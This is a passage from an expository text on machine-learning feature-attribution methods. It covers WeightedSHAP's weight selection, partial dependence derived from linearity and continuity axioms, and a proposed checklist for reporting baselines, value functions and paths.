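*WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) chooses the weights by how well the resulting ranking reproduces the prediction. It reveals the features in order of importance and sums, over all steps, the gap between the model's output and its expected output given the features revealed so far. In a simulation with a linear model and 100 features with pairwise correlations of 0.6, the total gap was 0.77 for WeightedSHAP and 1.65 for SHAP. Using only each feature's contribution when added last gave 1.49, because these contributions are the most informative in this setting but also the hardest to estimate.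 Later work such as *FW-Shapley* (2025) tries to estimate weighted values in real time.

The comparison of gaps is biased towards WeightedSHAP, which picks the weights with the smallest gap from 13 sets that include SHAP's equal weights. SHAP can therefore at best tie. Results on prediction accuracy are somewhat better evidence because WeightedSHAP doesn't optimise accuracy directly. On a fraud dataset, the top 14 features in WeightedSHAP's ranking reached 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and SHAP's ranking never reached that level. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of a good attribution and that other users may want to optimise something else.

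The theorem about small changes still applies to semivalues. In a model with one feature, that feature can only join the empty group, so the choice of weights makes no difference, and models A and B both score 1. The weights also make no difference for any sum of one-feature functions under the random-baseline version, because each feature contributes the same amount to every group. The theorem's proof uses only such sums. Dropping efficiency changes how a method divides interactions, but not its comparison with a distant baseline.

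Taimeskhanov and Garreau go further and keep only linearity and a continuity condition, under which models with nearly the same outputs get nearly the same scores. They begin with models so simple that the right scores seem clear. With two features a and b, both between 0 and 1, such a model outputs 1 if a lies in one interval and b lies in another, and 0 otherwise. If a lies in its interval for the input being explained, a's score is the length of b's interval. The reasoning is that when b's interval is long, b nearly always meets its condition, so a's condition matters more.

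Any continuous model can be approximated by a function that is constant on each of many small rectangles. Linearity gives this function's scores as a sum over the rectangles, and continuity extends the result to the model itself as the rectangles shrink. The score of a is then the model's average output when a keeps its value and b varies evenly from 0 to 1, which statisticians call *partial dependence*.

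However, the scores lose some basic properties. For the model f = a at the input (1, 1), a scores 1 and b scores ½, although the model ignores b. Subtracting the model's average output of ½ from both scores would fix this example, and the framework permits this because it leaves the choice of starting scores open. But then the user is again choosing between methods without an axiom that determines the choice.

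Taimeskhanov and Garreau also use a classical theorem of analysis to show that every linear and continuous method has the same form. Each score is a weighted total of the model's outputs, and the weights can depend on the feature and the input but not on the model. This describes the methods that become possible when completeness is dropped. One of them takes the difference between two queries, with a weight of +1 on the output at 1.1 and −1 on the output at 0.9. It gives model A a score of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and model B a score of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the sign shows which way the output moves between those two values. Partial dependence is also linear and continuous, but it gives both models a score of 1. Linearity and continuity therefore allow a method that shows the direction of change, but they don't favour it over one that doesn't.

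### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report more about their attribution methods rather than change them. Their 2026 survey ends with a ten-item reporting checklist built around five choices: the value function, the baseline, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule by which methods such as relevance propagation pass scores back through a network. They argue that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", so a heatmap or ranking means little unless readers know the assumptions behind it.

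This would resolve several confusions that arise in practice. The auditor who got a high score for ethnicity would know which value function produced it. Two analysts with different rankings could check whether they had used different baselines. For methods that work by removing features, a short report can even be exact, because Gevaert and Saeys define any such method by three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and how to combine the results. The survey's five choices don't include the last of these, so a study using WeightedSHAP would also have to state its weights.

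Reporting the baseline, value function and path doesn't get around the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, though, because the theorem already assumes that the user knows them. Even a complete description of the method doesn't help anyone tell model A from model B, because that takes information about the model. Günther and colleagues accordingly want explanations to come with facts about the model, such as its complexity or how stable its behaviour is around the input. A refusal notice that named the baseline applicant would make the lender's comparison clear, but it would also have to give the model's output at a slightly higher income to tell the applicant whether earning slightly more would help.
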